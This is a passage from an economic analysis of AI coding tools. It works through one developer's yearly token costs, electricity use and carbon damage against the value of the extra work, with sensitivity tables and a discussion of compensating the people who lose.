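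A finance department can limit these changes by choosing the default model, asking staff to start fresh sessions and setting a monthly allowance. A flat subscription also limits them, because the seller bears the risk of heavy use. Firms that lose their flat plans will have to manage that risk themselves, which takes some time even if their average bill stays the same.

An overrun may mean that developers found more tasks worth doing than the firm had expected, or that they wasted tokens on worthless ones because somebody else was paying. Usage figures alone can't show which happened. A uniform cap is a blunt remedy because it most affects the heaviest users, whose output rose most at the company that He and colleagues studied.

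## A worked account for one developer over one year

A firm can compare its token bill with the cost of a developer's time to work out how much useful work coding tools must add to pay for themselves. An American developer who works 230 eight-hour days a year works 1,840 hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives a median wage of $64.44 an hour. Benefits make up 30% of private labour costs, according to the Bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), so an hour of this developer's time costs about $64.44 ÷ 0.7, or $92. Rounding up to $100 to allow for equipment and office space brings the cost for the year to $184,000.

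Each hour the tools save counts here as an extra hour of work worth $100. That is reasonable for an average hour, since a firm wouldn't keep paying for work worth less. But the extra work may be worth less than average, because it includes tasks the firm hadn't thought worth doing before.

### Three levels of use

Couch spent about $17.50 a day on tokens:

**$17.50 × 230 days = $4,025 a year**

**$4,025 ÷ $100 an hour ≈ 40 hours, or 2.2% of the year**

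The energy and spending figures for each level of use have to come from the same person. Couch's $17.50 goes with 1.3 kWh, and Hausfather's 3.0 kWh a day goes with a larger bill. The Climate Brink doesn't give the cost of Hausfather's 3.2 billion tokens, but it reports that about 96% were cached and 0.4% were output. If the rest were new text stored for reuse, the tokens would cost $1,536 + $320 + $720 = $2,576 for 56 days, or $46 a day, at the Opus 4.5 prices that Couch lists. The actual cost was probably lower, because Hausfather sent some simple jobs to cheaper models. Nobody has published an energy estimate for a developer who spends $200 a day, so the last column applies Couch's 75 Wh per dollar.

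| | Low use | Middle use | High use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | $17.50 | $46 | $200 |
| Electricity per day | 1.3 kWh | 3.0 kWh | 15 kWh |
| Token bill for the year | $4,025 | $10,580 | $46,000 |
| Electricity for the year | 299 kWh | 690 kWh | 3,450 kWh |
| Part of the bill that pays for electricity, at 10 cents per kWh | $30 | $69 | $345 |
| Part of the bill that pays for labelling, at 2.5% | $101 | $265 | $1,150 |
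| Carbon dioxide, at 0.4 kg per kWh | 120 kg | 276 kg | 1,380 kg |
| Climate damage, at $200 per tonne | $24 | $55 | $276 |
| Hours of extra work that repay the token bill | 40 | 106 | 460 |
| Share of the working year | 2.2% | 5.8% | 25% |

The token bill is P, the buyer's price. It is also a fair estimate of R, the value of the resources used, because Anthropic's total spending in the third quarter of 2026 was about 3% more than its revenue. R already includes the seller's electricity and labelling, so adding them separately would count them twice. Climate damage is E, the external cost.

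- The electricity price is close to the 9.64 cents per kWh that industrial customers paid in August 2026, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). At the commercial rate of 14.47 cents, the middle case would cost $100 instead of $69.
- American power stations emitted 785 pounds of carbon dioxide per MWh in 2024, or 0.356 kg per kWh, according to the Energy Information Administration's *United States Electricity Profile 2024* (2025). The table rounds this up to 0.4 kg because some power is lost on the way to the customer and coal's share grew in 2025.
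- The labelling share is an assumption. Anthropic was discussing more than $1 billion of spending on training environments for 2026, which is a little over 2% of a year's sales at the rate of the first nine months.

Most developers are closer to the first column than the last. Anthropic says Claude Code costs companies an average of about $13 per developer per active day, and less than $30 for 90% of users. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, found that more than half of users cost under $100 a month in May 2026. The most expensive 1% each cost at least $2,452 that month. By comparison, $200 a day comes to about $3,800 a month.

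Some firms are already at that level. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely reports conversations with people at 15 companies. One of them, an engineer at a financial technology firm, said some developers there spend $500 a day. That comes to $115,000 over a year, and a developer would have to do 63% more useful work to repay it.

Pay also changes the break-even point. The lowest-paid tenth of American developers earn less than $82,460 a year. At that salary, an hour of work costs the employer about $57 with benefits, so the developer must save 71 hours to cover the $4,025 token bill. In a country where an hour costs the employer $30, the developer must save 134 hours, or 7.3% of the working year.

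The next table applies society's formula, V − R − E, to several sizes of gain. V is the value of the extra useful work, which is $18,400 for a 10% gain.

| Extra useful work | Low use | Middle use | High use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$400 | −$7,000 | −$42,600 |
| 5% | +$5,200 | −$1,400 | −$37,100 |
| 10% | +$14,400 | +$7,800 | −$27,900 |
| 25% | +$42,000 | +$35,400 | −$300 |
| 50% | +$88,000 | +$81,400 | +$45,700 |

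The buyer's result, V − P, differs from these figures only in leaving out climate damage. With high use and a 25% gain, the buyer breaks even and society loses $276 from climate damage.

On a flat subscription, the results for the employer and for society can differ widely. A middle-use developer on a $200 monthly plan costs the employer $2,400 a year, which 24 saved hours would cover. If the tools save 50 hours, the employer gains $2,600. The seller's average cost for that developer is $10,580, so it loses $8,180, and society is about $5,600 worse off. Part of the $10,580 is the cost of developing the model, which the seller has already paid. The previous section estimated that serving one more developer costs at most about 58 cents per dollar of tokens. If only that cost is counted, society's break-even would fall from 106 saved hours to about 62.

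### The price of carbon damage

The $200 per tonne is an estimate of the social cost of carbon, which the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) defines as the economic impact of emitting one more tonne, including effects on farming, property damage from natural disasters and energy bills. Most of the harm comes later, so economists discount it, reducing the value of future damage to make it comparable with costs today. The result depends heavily on the discount rate. Damage of $1,000 in a hundred years counts as $138 today at 2% a year, $52 at 3% and about $1 at 7%.

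The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a 2% discount rate for its central estimate in 2023. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the resulting values as $190 per tonne for emissions in 2020 and $210 for 2025, both in 2020 dollars. A 2.5% rate lowered the 2025 value to $130, and a 1.5% rate raised it to $360. In 2019, under the first Trump administration, the agency used values of $1 to $8, with discount rates of 7% and 3%. It counted only harm within the United States, although emissions there also cause warming elsewhere.

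The United States has had no official estimate of the social cost of carbon since President Trump withdrew the government's figures in January 2025. That May, the White House told agencies to stop putting a price on climate damage unless the law plainly requires it (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*).

Academic estimates vary even more. Tol's *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)* collects 14,884 estimates from 528 papers. The average is $411 per tonne of carbon, or about $112 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which weighs 3.67 times as much as the carbon in it. The most common estimates are $14 to $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, but a few very high ones pull up the average. The papers added in the latest version average about $171.

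Recent work often raises the figure by counting harms that older models omitted. Researchers at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography nearly doubled their estimate, to $97.20 per tonne, by adding damage to the oceans (Jacobo, 2026, *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change*). A study described in UC Davis' *The High Cost of Carbon* reached just over $280 by including other missing effects. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, measured how the world economy responds to global temperature, where earlier researchers had used each country's own. They found that 1°C of warming cuts world output by over 20% in the long run, which implies more than $1,200 per tonne.

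| Estimate | Price per tonne of carbon dioxide | Damage from the middle case's 276 kg |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2019 | $1 to $8 | $0.28 to $2 |
| Scripps, with ocean damage | $97 | $27 |
| Average in Tol's database | $112 | $31 |
| EPA, 2023, for emissions in 2025 | $130 to $360 | $36 to $99 |
| UC Davis study | $280 | $77 |
| Bilal and Känzig | $1,200 | $331 |

The estimates use dollars of different years, but adjusting for inflation would matter little given how widely they vary. Even the highest figure is about 3% of the middle case's token bill, so someone who thinks the EPA's 2023 estimate is far too low can still reach the same conclusion about one developer's use.

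### What would turn the account negative

If the middle-use developer produces 10% more useful work, the gain is worth $18,400, which leaves about $7,800 after subtracting the token bill and the climate damage. The 10% figure is cautious compared with the 20% rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues measured for supervised agents. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Buyer | Society |
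|---|---|---|
| None | +$7,800 | +$7,800 |
| Nobody uses half of the extra output | −$1,400 | −$1,400 |
| Review and repairs take 57% of the saved hours | −$2,600 | −$2,700 |
| Token prices double, but the seller's costs don't | −$2,800 | +$7,800 |
| Token prices double because the seller's costs do | −$2,800 | −$2,800 |
| A charge of $535 a year for scraped data | +$7,300 | +$7,800 |
| Electricity use is ten times higher | +$7,200 | +$6,600 |

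Unused output is the most serious threat, because the account turns negative once 42% of the extra work is wasted. One founder told Gergely that people who spend $1,000 a day were "just producing junk that never ships or is not useful". The newsletter also describes developers who run agents only to climb their company's token rankings. For them V is zero and the whole bill is a loss. These are anecdotes, and another manager in the same article said that engineering had become so fast that it was waiting for the product and design teams.

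Repairs have a similar effect. The 57% comes from the worked example in the section on quality. The middle-use developer could spend about 78 extra hours a year on repairs, or 20 minutes a day, before losing the net benefit. A low-use developer with the same 10% gain would still be about $5,200 ahead if half of the extra output went unused, or $3,900 ahead after the repairs, but the two together would leave no net benefit.

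Doubling the price hurts the buyer in either version. If the seller's costs haven't changed, society loses nothing as long as the developer keeps working the same way. But the higher price gives the buyer a reason to cancel, and cancelling would lose society the $7,800. The low-use developer's employer would still be more than $10,000 ahead if the price doubled.

Bills can also rise without any change in list prices. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had the same price per token as Opus 4.6, but it divided text into more tokens, and Jellyfish found that the same workload cost 40% more. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average at $6 per developer per day, less than half the current $13. Much of that increase probably comes from heavier use, which may also have increased output.

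Paying for scraped data can't plausibly change the result. The $535 is the highest yearly charge from the section on web data, and the charge would have to reach about $7,800, nearly three-quarters of the token bill, to cancel the buyer's gain.

Electricity alone would not cancel the gain either, unless use were more than 60 times the estimate. Ten times the estimated use would add $621 in power costs and $497 in climate damage. This is a harsh test, since the token price presumably already covers the seller's power.

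Several pessimistic assumptions together can make the account negative. The Energy Information Administration's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026) lists data centres among the causes of growing electricity demand in a year when coal generation rose by 85 TWh and CO2 emissions from coal by 78 million tonnes, or about 0.92 kg per extra kWh. If coal supplied all of the developer's electricity, use were ten times higher and each tonne of CO2 did $1,200 of damage, the account would end about $400 below zero. It stays positive if any one of these three assumptions returns to its original value.

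A 10% gain doesn't cover the high-use developer's tokens, which cost $200 a day, or $46,000 a year. The heaviest quarter of users at the company that He and colleagues studied roughly tripled their pull requests. If this developer did the same, the tokens would be worth their cost as long as one in eight of the extra pull requests was as useful as the old ones. A firm that can't tell whether the extra pull requests are that useful risks wasting $46,000 a year on each such developer.

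### What the account leaves out

The net benefit doesn't show who bears the losses. Labellers, open-source maintainers and families living near data centres may get nothing from this developer's extra work.

The account also leaves out any skill the developer loses, because nobody has a reliable money value for it. A loss of only 4% in the developer's other work would cancel the middle case's $7,800.

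The account also assumes that people put the saved hours to use. If a firm with five developers decides it now needs only four, it saves a salary, but society gains only when the fifth finds other useful work. At the median pay of $135,980, six months without a job costs that person about $68,000, as much as nearly nine middle-use developers add in a year. But if cheaper software leads firms to commission more of it, the tools may create jobs.

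The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of developers and testers will grow by 185,400, or 10%, between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. It expects demand from AI, connected devices and automation to drive much of this growth. The projection is some evidence against a collapse in programming jobs, but it doesn't separate the effect of coding tools from other causes, and individual developers could still lose their jobs.

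### Whether winners can make up for losers

Some people reject adding up gains and losses across different people. Someone who pays for a painful visit to the dentist also gets the benefit, so it makes sense for them to weigh the two. But when an employer gains $7,820 and people elsewhere suffer $55 of climate damage, nobody experiences the net gain of $7,765. On this view, however large the gain, the loss still needs a justification, such as consent from the people harmed or a payment to them.

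Economists who use the Kaldor-Hicks test reply that the employer could pay the $55 and still have a large net gain. Refusing every change that harms anyone would block almost all changes, including better products that take customers from older ones. They add that accepting many changes that pass the test makes most people richer over time, since those who lose from one usually gain from another. Governments can help the worst off through taxes and benefits, without settling who owes what for each developer's tokens.

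A common objection is that the people who gain seldom compensate those who lose. Nothing transfers $55 from this employer to people harmed by climate change, many of whom aren't born yet. Investing the $55 at 2% a year would give them about $400 in a century, but only if somebody sets the money aside. Gains and losses also don't even out over time if the same people keep losing. A household with a low income, a higher power bill and no use for business software may have little to gain from the next change either. An extra dollar on that household's bill probably matters more to it than an extra dollar of profit matters to a software firm, although the account gives them equal weight.

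Compensating for the harms that have a rough price would cost about $82 per developer a year, or 0.8% of the token bill. Climate damage accounts for $55 of this in the middle case. Paying labellers for unpaid hours would add about $13, on the estimate in the section on labelling, and a fund for open-source projects and question-and-answer sites about $14. The total doesn't cover higher household power bills, lost skill or lost jobs. But a buyer who gains thousands of dollars can't plausibly claim that adding these payments to the price would make the tools not worth buying. People who object to the losses can therefore press for the payments without asking anyone to give up the tools.
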